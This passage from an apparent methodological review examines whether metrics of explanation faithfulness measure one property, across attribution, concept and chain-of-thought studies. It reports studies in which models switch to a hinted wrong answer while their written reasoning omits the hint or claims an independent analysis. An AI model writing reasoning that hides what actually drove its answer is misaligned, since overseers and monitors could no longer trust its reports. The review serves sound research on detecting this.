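| Tomsett and colleagues | CIFAR-10, one network | 10,000 images, separately for each method | Single pixels |
| Stassin and colleagues | ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two network designs | Average scores of 12 methods | Pixels or patches, black by default |
| Barr and colleagues | Five tabular datasets, two models each | 13 or 14 set-ups, each run three times | Table columns, with random noise for the prediction gap |
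| Saifullah and colleagues | Eight document datasets, four models | 13 methods, ranked for each dataset and model | Words and image patches |

The two studies differ most in what the researchers averaged before computing correlations. Tomsett and colleagues held the method fixed and compared images, so their near-zero correlations don't show whether the metrics score the same methods highly. Saifullah and colleagues averaged over documents first, which removes most of the variation between individual inputs. The studies conflict only where both rank methods, as they do for the two orders of deletion.

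That conflict may be partly due to which methods each study compared. Tomsett and colleagues ranked only five, counting the edge detector. The 13 in the document study included several simple gradient methods that did badly on most metrics, and such clear failures raise the correlations between metrics. In the study by Stassin and colleagues, all the methods had very similar average ranks on the faithfulness metrics for one of the networks, so small errors could reorder them. But that study also included three dummy methods, so including a wide range of methods doesn't guarantee that metrics will agree.

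The kind of data and the replacement values probably matter too. Painting over one pixel of an edge leaves most of the edge in place, whereas replacing a word removes a whole unit of meaning. The document study used the same feature groups and replacement values to evaluate explanations as to produce them. One of its methods, feature ablation, removes each word and records the drop in the model's score. The faithfulness estimate repeats this calculation, so feature ablation should do almost perfectly on it. Methods that share a removal procedure with all the metrics have an advantage on all of them, which makes the metrics agree more.

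Some of the contrast may come from the choice of correlation coefficient, since Kendall's usually gives lower values than Spearman's. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.73, like the one Stassin and colleagues found on ImageNet, corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.90. Their most strongly correlated faithfulness metrics may therefore have agreed about as well as those in the document study. However, Barr and colleagues calculated both coefficients and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

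The correlation between two metrics can vary even when their formulas stay the same. The two complexity metrics that agreed almost perfectly on photographs belong to a group of three whose correlations with one another were only about 0.54 to 0.66 on documents. It isn't clear how much the number of methods or the averaging affects the correlations between metrics, because none of the four studies tested this.

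### Consequences for the four views

The document study is the best evidence so far for a single property measured with error. If metrics that use an explanation in such different ways rank 13 methods similarly, it's reasonable to call some methods generally better than others. But random error doesn't explain the rest of the pattern. Sensitivity-n's correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 would rise to 1 after correction for measurement error only if the metrics' reliabilities were about that low too. Sensitivity-n ranked the methods very similarly whether it removed 20, 40 or 60 percent of the features, which suggests that it is much more reliable than that.

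People who divide faithfulness into several properties often separate features that are enough to produce an output from features that the output depends on. On documents, methods that did well at identifying one kind tended to do well at identifying the other. This should happen when the effects of features are mostly additive, as the algebra for comprehensiveness and sufficiency showed earlier, but Saifullah and colleagues didn't measure how additive the effects were. Even if the two properties differ in meaning, the difference had little effect on the ranking of methods on documents, though it could have had a large effect on CIFAR-10.

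The five metrics that agree also come from all three groups in Shanklin and colleagues' scheme (correspondence, dependence and retained support). This counts against the idea that the choice of claim changes which method is best. It counts less against Shanklin and colleagues' argument about single explanations, because two metrics can rank methods alike on average and still disagree about many individual outputs. Sensitivity-n fits their view well, because if an explanation is meant to predict the size of each change, its scale is part of the claim, and a metric that ignores scale tests something else.

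Sceptics can object that the metrics may agree because all five replace features with the same values. A method that finds the words whose replacement most confuses the model could do well on all five, even if the model hardly relied on those words in the original document. The agreement can't be due to fragile models, because each ranking compares methods on the same model and the same documents.

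Agreement on which methods are best also does not settle which explanation to believe. Saifullah and colleagues judged the three strongest methods overall to be occlusion, raw attention weights and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. When they applied all three to one model on a collection of scanned documents, image patches made up 59 percent of the top tenth of features in the occlusion explanation, 83 percent for attention and 18 percent for integrated gradients.

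## Whether scores follow the property named or the way the metric is built

The five metrics that agreed on documents all replaced removed features with the same values, so their agreement could come from a shared property or from this shared procedure. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can distinguish the two, and Li and colleagues built one for concept-based explanations.

### Eight ways to test a concept

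A language model represents each token by a *hidden state* $h$, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. In the simplest case, a concept is a direction $v$ in the space of these lists, and $v^\top h$ measures how active the concept is. For example, one concept from Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters, is active on words such as "north", "west" and "eastern".

If the model uses a concept, tampering with it should change the output. Li and colleagues tamper in two ways:

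$$h_{\text{gradient}} = h+\varepsilon v, \qquad h_{\text{ablation}} = h-\frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v.$$

The gradient version adds a vanishingly small amount of the concept. Ablation removes all of it and otherwise changes the hidden state as little as possible. The researchers then record one of four effects on the model's prediction of the next token:

- the change in the loss, which is the model's error
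- the divergence between the old and new probabilities of all tokens
- the change in the score of the token that the model had predicted
- the change in the score of the token that actually came next

That makes eight possible measures of faithfulness. The researchers left out the gradient version of divergence because it was too slow, and checked the reliability of the other seven on 200 concepts. Half were single neurons, and half came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden state using a few active directions.

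Each measure scored the concepts on ten batches of text. Cronbach's alpha then estimates how consistent the batches are:

$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2}\right),$$

where $J$ is the number of batches, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the scores in batch $j$, and $\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$ is the variance of the concepts' total scores. If the batches had nothing in common, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the batch variances, and alpha would be 0.

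The gradient version of loss fell below the 0.9 threshold, so Li and colleagues dropped it. They suspect that training couples the gradient and the loss. This is plausible because training pushes the average gradient of the loss towards zero, which would leave mostly noise in any one batch. Six measures remained, four using ablation and two using the gradient. Both gradient measures use a token's score.

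### Measures that share parts

Li and colleagues report that the six measures correlate moderately, at around 0.5 on average. That average combines very different groups, as the table shows. In calculating it, Li and colleagues treat the predicted and true tokens' scores as one kind of output, and include the results for other layers and for GPT-2.

| Kendall correlations | Pythia, layer 1 | Pythia, layer 3 (main result) | Pythia, layer 5 | GPT-2, layer 6 |
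|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different perturbation, different output | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Same perturbation, different output | 0.44 to 0.61 | 0.35 to 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.46 |
| Different perturbation, same output | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.44 to 0.47 |
| Same perturbation, same output | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.92 |
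| A faithfulness measure and a readability measure | −0.02 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.40 |

Kendall correlations look low to anyone used to Pearson's. If the scores are normally distributed, one can convert them with

$$r=\sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right),$$

so a Kendall correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. By that standard, the measures agree better overall than they seem to. But the correlations of 0.13 to 0.17 convert only to between 0.20 and 0.26, while those of 0.58 to 0.60 convert to about 0.80.

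Noise explains very little of the gap. In the main result, the six measures have reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.97, and correcting for unreliability raises a correlation from 0.26 to about 0.27. The sample of 200 concepts is also large enough that two unrelated measures would rarely correlate above 0.09 or below -0.09.

A single factor doesn't fit either. Four measures can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if a single factor explained their correlations, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs would give the same product each time. For three ablation measures, which use the loss, the divergence and the true token's score, and a gradient measure that uses the true token's score, the products are 0.65, 0.16 and 0.15 after conversion to Pearson correlations. A defender of the error view would have to say that measures with parts in common also make the same systematic errors.

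Results from the first layer of Pythia need more caution because the four ablation measures have reliabilities of only 0.51 to 0.81 there, so none would have passed the 0.9 threshold. Correcting for noise also gives an impossible correlation of 1.34 between ablation with the loss and ablation with the divergence, which have a converted correlation of 0.73 and reliabilities of 0.51 and 0.58. Alpha may underestimate their reliability, or the two measures may share errors because they ablate the same concepts on the same text.

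### Why the parts matter

The two perturbations can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose that everything after the chosen layer is linear, so that a token's score is $w^\top h$ for some fixed $w$. Then the sizes of the two changes are

$$|\Delta_{\text{gradient}}|=\varepsilon\,|w^\top v|, \qquad |\Delta_{\text{ablation}}|=\frac{|v^\top h|}{v^\top v}\,|w^\top v|.$$

Ablation takes into account how active the concept was, but the gradient doesn't. For example, if two concepts have directions of length 1 and the token's score is twice as sensitive to concept A as to concept B, A scores twice as high as B on the gradient measure. But if A has an activation of 0.5 and B has an activation of 3, B scores three times as high as A on ablation.

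Shanklin and colleagues could reasonably say that these measures test different claims. The gradient tests whether adding a little more of the concept would change the output, and ablation tests whether the output depended on the amount already there. In that case, measures that use the same perturbation agree because they test the same claim.

The choice of which output to measure is harder to defend as a choice about which claim to test. A language model turns its token scores into probabilities, and raising every score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A concept that did only this shouldn't count as important, but it would register on both token-score measures, though not on loss or divergence. It would also make the predicted and true tokens' scores move together, which may partly explain why those two measures correlate at about 0.9. Li and colleagues explain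 that agreement by noting that a well-trained model's predictions tend to match the true tokens. If uniform shifts are common, both token-score measures are counting changes that don't affect the model's probabilities, and part of the clustering is method variance.

### Faithfulness and readability

Li and colleagues compared faithfulness with readability, how easily people can understand a concept. To measure readability, they collect the tokens that activate a concept most (the input side) or the tokens that the concept makes most likely (the output side). They then calculate how similar those tokens are, using either the distance or the cosine between the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them). A concept that activates on "north", "west" and "eastern" scores well.

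The researchers read the low correlations between faithfulness and readability as a sign that the two are distinct. But some of these correlations are higher than those between faithfulness measures with no parts in common, so the measures fail Campbell and Fiske's second criterion. In the main result, ablation with divergence correlates at 0.30 with one readability measure and at 0.17 with each gradient measure. In GPT-2, it correlates at 0.21 to 0.40 with all four readability measures and at 0.13 and 0.14 with the gradient measures.

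The failure may partly come from pooling two kinds of concept. On average, the autoencoder's concepts score better than the neurons on every measure, and pooling a better group with a worse one raises all the correlations, including those between faithfulness and readability.

The readability measures cover two properties, input and output readability, each measured with the same two formulas. Their scores do follow the property rather than the formula.

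| Readability measures, main result | Kendall correlations |
|---|---|
| Same side, different formula | 0.50 and 0.38 |
| Different side, same formula | 0.10 and 0.06 |
| Different side, different formula | 0.08 and 0.14 |

These results meet the first three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The test is easy to pass, however, because both formulas for a given side use the same tokens, and distance and cosine are closely related.

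Readability can also be checked against human ratings, an outside check that faithfulness lacks. Three people rated the concepts, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 to 0.79 with one another. On the input side, the cosine measure correlated at 0.56 with the ratings and the distance measure at only 0.19, although the two measures correlated at 0.50 with each other and had reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.98. A measure can therefore be consistent and agree moderately with a good one, yet still track the property poorly. A score based on GPT-4 failed the reliability threshold but correlated at 0.54 with the input ratings, almost as high as the cosine measure. Without ratings or a substitute, nobody can tell whether ablation or the gradient measures faithfulness better.

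### The comparison that is missing

The matrix can't show whether scores depend more on the procedure than on the property, because faithfulness is never measured in the same way as another property. All the faithfulness measures involve altering the hidden state, and none of the readability measures do. Correlations between the two groups could be low because the properties differ, because the procedures differ, or both.

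A better comparison would also use ablation and the gradient to measure a second property, such as selectivity, which is whether altering the concept affects only related tokens. For example, removing the concept for compass directions should change predictions about geography but not about cooking. If ablation-based faithfulness correlated more strongly with ablation-based selectivity than with gradient-based faithfulness, the procedure would influence scores more than the property does. The invented table with two baselines had this pattern, but Li and colleagues' data are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

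A faithfulness measure that doesn't alter one concept at a time would also help. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that checking concept explanations requires a surrogate, a model that combines the concepts to compute the output. Agreement between a surrogate-based test and ablation would be better evidence of a shared property than agreement between two ablation measures.

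### One metric with different replacements

The most obvious part of a feature attribution metric to vary is what replaces a removed pixel. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) applied 14 attribution methods to eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. It correlated the metrics' scores across images, separately for each method, and averaged the correlations over the methods. Most metrics correlated weakly with one another, but versions of one metric with different replacements usually correlated strongly.

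| Spearman correlations on ImageNet | Mean colour and blur | Mean colour and random colours | Blur and random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most important first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, least important first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most important first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, least important first | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Deletion of whole segments, most important first | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

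On this evidence, a metric's formula affects its scores more than the replacement does. Gevaert and colleagues advise researchers to settle on a suitable replacement first instead of running every metric with several. That advice may be too optimistic, because Stassin and colleagues found that changing the replacement significantly affected the metrics' values.

Differences between the photographs could produce some of the high correlations. Gevaert and colleagues define a deletion score as the average of the network's raw output during deletion, not the drop from its starting value, and they remove at most 15 percent of the pixels. Suppose the network gives one photograph a score of 20 and another a score of 8, and deletion lowers each score by one to three points. The first photograph will have the higher average whichever explanation is tested and whatever replaces the deleted pixels.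 Insertion curves begin with a blank image, so the starting score doesn't affect them in this way, and their correlations between mean and random colours are much lower. But their correlations between mean colour and blur are still 0.89, so starting scores can't account for all of the high correlations.

Gevaert and colleagues also found strong negative correlations between curves that begin with the most important pixels and curves that begin with the least important, and concluded that the pairs are largely redundant. As in Tomsett and colleagues' study, the interpretation depends on whether the scores are raw. Negative correlations between raw scores mean agreement, but if the researchers had already reversed one of the scores, they would mean conflict, which differences in the photographs' starting scores could easily cause.

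They recommend a pilot study to find metrics that rank methods consistently across images but correlate weakly with each other. This advice assumes that each metric captures a different property, in which case it is sensible. If the metrics are all supposed to measure one property, a weak correlation between two consistent metrics is a sign that at least one of them is faulty, yet someone following the advice would tend to keep both.

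### Metrics that behave alike under noise

The main evidence that scores follow the named property comes from Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They tested ten metrics in five categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity and randomisation. Their framework, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the input or to the model's weights and describes each metric by four numbers between 0 and 1:

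1. How similar the metric's scores remain after noise too weak to change the model's prediction.
2. How much the scores differ after noise strong enough to change it.
3. How often an explanation method keeps its rank after the weak noise.
4. How often a score gets worse after the strong noise.

Metrics in the same category had more similar sets of four numbers than metrics in different categories, on all four image datasets. Hedström et al. contrast this with the low correlations that Tomsett et al. and Gevaert et al. found, and suggest that their method gives a more comprehensive answer. They acknowledge that the correlations vary greatly within each group and that the question needs more research.

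But they correlated the metrics' test profiles, not the scores the metrics give to explanations. Two faithfulness metrics could have identical profiles and still rank explanations in opposite orders, just as a history exam and a maths exam could be equally repeatable and equally disrupted by a fire alarm without the same students doing well on both.

Each profile also has only four numbers, so a high correlation can arise by chance. Two random orderings of four values have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. On ImageNet, the published profiles of the two faithfulness metrics (faithfulness correlation and a deletion curve) correlate at −0.4 when the noise is in the input and at 0.8 when it is in the weights. On handwritten digits, the profiles of faithfulness correlation and a robustness metric also correlate at 0.8 for both kinds of noise.

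Even a clear difference between categories would not show whether the property or the procedure caused it, because metrics in the same category also share a procedure. Both faithfulness metrics remove pixels, both robustness metrics recompute the explanation on slightly altered inputs, and both localisation metrics compare the explanation with a marked region of the image. The shared procedure alone could make metrics in one category react to noise in similar ways.

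The profiles are more useful as evidence about noise. On the digits, faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank after the weak noise only 19 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected by chance for six methods. On ImageNet, with three methods, the figures were 33 and 34 percent, and chance would give 33. The deletion curve did better, at about 30 percent on the digits and 71 percent on ImageNet. For single images, then, faithfulness correlation can disagree with other metrics because its rankings are nearly random. Near-random rankings can't explain disagreements among the concept measures, whose reliabilities mostly exceed 0.9.

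### How far the clustering goes

There is therefore good evidence that concept measures cluster by implementation, though it comes from only two small language models, and the gradient measures were confined to token scores. For attribution metrics, the effect depends on which part of the implementation changes. Changing the replacement colour made little difference in some comparisons and a large difference in others. In the document study, the share of features removed hardly affected how sensitivity-n ranked the methods.

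The stronger claim, that scores depend more on the procedure than on the property, remains untested. Testing it would require measuring at least two properties with the same set of procedures, and deciding beforehand which procedures the claim covers. Otherwise a sceptic could count the gap between ablation and the gradient as method variance, while Shanklin and colleagues could count it as a difference between two legitimate questions.

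## Whether tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness capture one property

In a hint test, a researcher can keep the model, the question, the hint and the reasoning text fixed, and change only the method of deciding whether the text acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and three automatic classifiers then scored the same texts:

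- A set of 38 search patterns looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4 percent of the texts as faithful.
- A pipeline used the same patterns, then had three language models vote on every text the patterns had missed. It counted 82.6 percent as faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7 percent as faithful.

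The pipeline can only add passes to those from the patterns, so its rate had to be at least as high as theirs. Its rate differs from Sonnet's largely because the two use different criteria. In one of Young's examples, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The patterns pass this text because it *mentions* the hint, but Sonnet fails it because the text doesn't present the answer as *dependent* on the hint.

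Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one has some support. The model had switched to the hinted answer in every case, so its claim of an independent analysis is probably false. But someone who monitors a model for outside influence might need only the mention of the hint, because it shows where to look. Shanklin and colleagues would say that the two classifiers test different claims.

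### A low kappa can mean a stricter cutoff

Young measures agreement between the pipeline and Sonnet with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes a text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. But two classifiers with different pass rates can't reach 1, and the last column of the table gives the highest value that their pass rates allow.

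| Kind of hint | Pipeline passes (%) | Sonnet passes (%) | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion, such as a professor's | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| An answer the model supposedly gave before | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| An improperly obtained answer | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Grading code that reveals the answer | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

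The kappa of 0.06 is almost as high as it could be given how many texts each classifier passed, although it looks like the worst disagreement. Sonnet passed 1,097 texts with an opinion hint, and the pipeline passed 1,095 of those. The two classifiers could therefore be applying a strict and a lenient cutoff to a single scale, which would fit the view that there is one property. The same pattern would appear if mention and dependence were separate properties, because a text can hardly give the professor's opinion as its reason without mentioning it.

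For metadata, Sonnet passed 297 texts that the pipeline failed, and the pipeline passed 151 that Sonnet failed, so a stricter cutoff can't explain the results. In one case, a model wrote only that its answer fitted the "expected format". Sonnet counted this as a reference to the metadata, but the pipeline's patterns found none of their keywords. Sonnet may have been too generous, or the patterns may have been too crude.

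Young had no human labels that could show which. With them, Young could have measured how often each classifier misapplies its own criterion, but could not have determined whether mention or dependence is the right criterion.

The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9 percent, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Some of the change in ranking may arise because the models follow different mixes of hints. The score of a model that mostly follows hints from professors will fall more under Sonnet than that of a model that mostly follows hints in grading code, even if both write about each kind of hint in the same way.

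### Leaving out the hint

All three classifiers assume that a faithful text has to acknowledge the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava dispute this. They argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. Nauta and colleagues draw a similar distinction between completeness and correctness. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting the hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

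They first ran hint tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed, regardless of the dataset or hint. They then gave the failed chains two other tests. In many settings, more than 20 percent passed the filler test, and the highest rate was 60 percent, for Llama-3.2-3B. Of that model's failed chains to which the unlearning test applies, at least half passed it.

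The filler results show that the same text can pass one test and fail another, as one would expect if omitting a cause and not depending on the text are different faults. The unlearning results are weaker evidence, because a pass rate of 50 percent is barely higher than the 45.6 percent that Mitsuhashi and colleagues got with irrelevant sentences on a LLaMA model of the same size, although the two studies used different questions.

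It was also hard to tell which chains had failed. The language model used to detect acknowledgements agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time, but it found only 31 percent of the real acknowledgements, and only 36 percent of those it reported were real. High agreement is easy to reach when most texts acknowledge nothing. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

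Their next experiment gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They drew 128 samples per question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ such samples would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 samples but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in visual marks beside the answer.

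Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that was truly unfaithful wouldn't mention the hint however often one asked. But the measure rises with $k$ for any model that ever mentions the hint. If every sample independently had a 13 percent chance of doing so, the probability for 16 samples would be

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89.$$

That would leave 87 percent of individual texts without an acknowledgement, and a user normally reads only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But the growth will differ if the starting rates differ enough. With a 0.1 percent chance per sample, the probability of at least one mention in 16 samples is still below 2 percent, which would look flat on a graph.

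Their strongest experiment asks how much of the hint's influence passes through the text. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain of thought the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big].$$

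The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If that reasoning had no influence on the answer, the answer would stay the same. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect. Hints in metadata affected the answer mainly directly, rather than through the reasoning.

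These results count against the idea that such texts are afterthoughts. They don't show that the texts are accurate, because the dubious physics in the earlier example would also produce a large indirect effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* therefore gives good grounds for separating the question of whether the answer depends on the text from the question of whether the text names the causes of the answer. It does not give good grounds for calling the texts faithful in both respects.

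### Weak correlations with an internal test

Tests with very different procedures could still rank chains of thought in the same order. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared several existing tests with a new one that intervenes on the model's internal state:

1. Record the hidden state at the point where the model answers, once with only the question and once after its chain of thought.
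2. Use a sparse autoencoder to find which concepts are active in each state, and keep those active in both.
3. Remove these shared concepts from the state for the question alone, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

If $r$ is the original state, $r'$ the state without the shared concepts and $\hat y$ the answer, the score is

$$\Delta p = P(\hat y\mid r)-P(\hat y\mid r').$$

A high score means that concepts active after the chain of thought also support the answer the model gives without it. Removing an equal number of other active concepts had much less effect, so the result isn't just damage from removing any active concepts.

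For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, $\Delta p$ correlated with the corruption tests at about 0.10 and with the unlearning test at 0.25. It correlated at 0.30 with a circuit-based score, which compares a map of the model's internal computation with the structure of the written reasoning. The published confidence intervals imply that the unlearning test covered only about 100 questions, so the true correlation with that test could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.43.

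Noise in $\Delta p$ is unlikely to explain why these numbers are so low. With another model, scores from different autoencoders correlated above 0.8. If we take 0.8 as the reliability of $\Delta p$ and suppose a corruption test has a reliability of only 0.3, correcting for noise raises 0.10 to about 0.20. However, Llama-3.1-8B may be an unlucky choice, because its $\Delta p$ varied more from layer to layer than the other four models' did.

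A higher circuit-based score means a less faithful chain of thought, while a higher $\Delta p$ means a more faithful one. Wang and colleagues don't mention reversing either score before calculating the correlation. If they didn't, the positive correlation of 0.30 means that the two tests tend to disagree.

Wang and colleagues call the weak correlations between $\Delta p$ and older tests "expected, not a deficiency", and take them as confirmation that $\Delta p$ adds a "complementary signal". They present the comparison as a check for redundancy, so a low correlation counts in the metric's favour. But a high correlation would have looked good too, as evidence that $\Delta p$ measures the same thing as the older tests. If both outcomes favour the metric, we can't use the comparison to determine whether $\Delta p$ measures faithfulness.

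Some results could count against the claim that these tests are complementary measures of faithfulness. A test might fail to separate true from false explanations of a model whose reasons are known. It might also correlate much more strongly with something other than faithfulness, such as the model's confidence, than with the other tests. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.3, that probability can't fall by more than 0.3, so $\Delta p$ has a lower ceiling on hard questions. For Qwen3-8B, $\Delta p$ averaged 0.92 on easy science questions and 0.64 on LogiQA. If confidence predicted $\Delta p$ well within a dataset and the other faithfulness tests hardly predicted it at all, it would be hard to keep calling the tests complementary.

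Even measures built from the same autoencoder hardly agreed. Wang and colleagues also calculated how much the active concepts in the two states overlap. Across their models and datasets, an above-average $\Delta p$ was only 8 percent more likely, in relative terms, when the overlap was above average. They conclude that overlap shows which concepts the two states share but not whether the answer depends on them.

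### A necessity score that points the wrong way

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) accept a result as evidence against one of their metrics. They split faithfulness into three requirements. A chain of thought is *sufficient* if one can work out the answer from it, *complete* if the prompt adds no further information about the answer, and *necessary* if changing it would change the answer. They consider the three logically independent and require all of them, so their account treats faithfulness as several properties.

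They measure necessity in two ways. One score compares the probabilities of the possible answers with and without access to the chain of thought,

$$\text{KL-Nec}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big),$$

where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought, $A$ the answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The other is the share of the answer's gradient that falls on the chain of thought. Both should be higher when the model relies more on its reasoning.

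To check the scores, Jia and colleagues needed two models whose order they already knew. They took difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer, and had four language models judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The gradient score also ranked Qwen3-8B first, but the probability score ranked it second by a statistically significant margin. Jia and colleagues judged the probability score unreliable on its own and made the gradient scores their main measures.

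With only two models, a score unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. A statistically significant result shows that the two models differ on the score, but not that the score measures faithfulness. The results are therefore only weak evidence for the gradient score and against the other one.

The check also compares different properties. Acknowledging a hint is a matter of completeness by Jia and colleagues' own definitions, and they point out that a chain of thought can be necessary while omitting relevant information from the prompt. DeepSeek's model might have relied more on its reasoning and mentioned the hint less often, in which case the probability score would have been right about necessity and the gradient score wrong.

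### Training on one test and scoring on the others

A correlation can't show whether making explanations better on one test makes them better on another. Sun and colleagues tried this directly, with three models and two datasets, LogiQA and the science questions of OpenBookQA:

1. Have the model write 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. Score them all with one test, and pick out the best and the worst.
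3. Train the model either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst.
4. Have the trained model answer new questions, and score its chains of thought on every test.

The table shows in how many of the 12 runs (three models, two datasets and two training methods) each score rose. CC-SHAP was too slow to use for training.

| Trained on | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing | Unlearning | CC-SHAP |
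|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding a mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Filler | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

When Sun and colleagues trained on a corruption test, the score on that test rose in 43 of 48 runs, or 90 percent. Scores on the other corruption tests rose in 67 percent of comparisons (the 45 of 72 for OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 for LogiQA mentioned earlier). If the tests measured one property with a little noise, the second figure should have been closer to the first. Each trained model supplies three of the 144 comparisons, so they carry less information than 144 separate experiments would.

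Training on a corruption test improved scores on the unlearning test more often than it improved scores on other corruption tests. The unlearning score improved in 40 of 48 runs (83 percent), and the CC-SHAP score improved in 42. The unlearning result counts against the view that scores depend mainly on procedure. If they did, training on one corruption test should have improved the others more often, because they all edit the text, while the unlearning test changes the model's weights.

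Sun and colleagues conclude that training on the unlearning test carries over to other tests more reliably than training on the corruption tests does. Their count excludes one LogiQA run, which they describe as exceptionally poor, in which training on unlearning lowered all four corruption scores. The table includes that run and shows that training on unlearning improved corruption scores in 36 of 48 comparisons, or 75 percent. This is still somewhat higher than the 67 percent for training on one corruption test and measuring another.

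The sizes of the changes fit a single property less well than the counts do. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proved that if one factor lay behind all the scores, the scores on two tests not used in training should change in a fixed proportion. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test raised the unlearning score by an average of 0.040 and lowered the paraphrasing score by 0.003. Training on added mistakes raised the unlearning score by 0.010 and lowered the paraphrasing score by 0.019. A single factor can't produce both proportions, though each average covers only six runs and the changes are small.

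### Sensitivity and invariance

The clearest conflict is between the added-mistakes and paraphrasing tests. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs. For Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, the confidence intervals for the drop exclude zero with both training methods, so it probably wasn't caused by the chance selection of test questions. But the conflict depends on the dataset, since the paraphrasing score fell in all six runs on OpenBookQA and in only two of six on LogiQA.

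Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing test rewards *invariance* (an unchanged answer), while the other three corruption tests reward *sensitivity* (a changed answer). If training only made a model more likely to change its answer after any edit, its scores would rise on the three sensitivity tests and fall on paraphrasing, but its chains of thought would be no more accurate.

Sun and colleagues' experiment with merged models closely resembles this. They took versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on different corruption tests and added their weight changes together in pairs. All six combinations scored higher than the original model on the three sensitivity tests and lower on paraphrasing, even when one member of the pair had been trained on paraphrasing.

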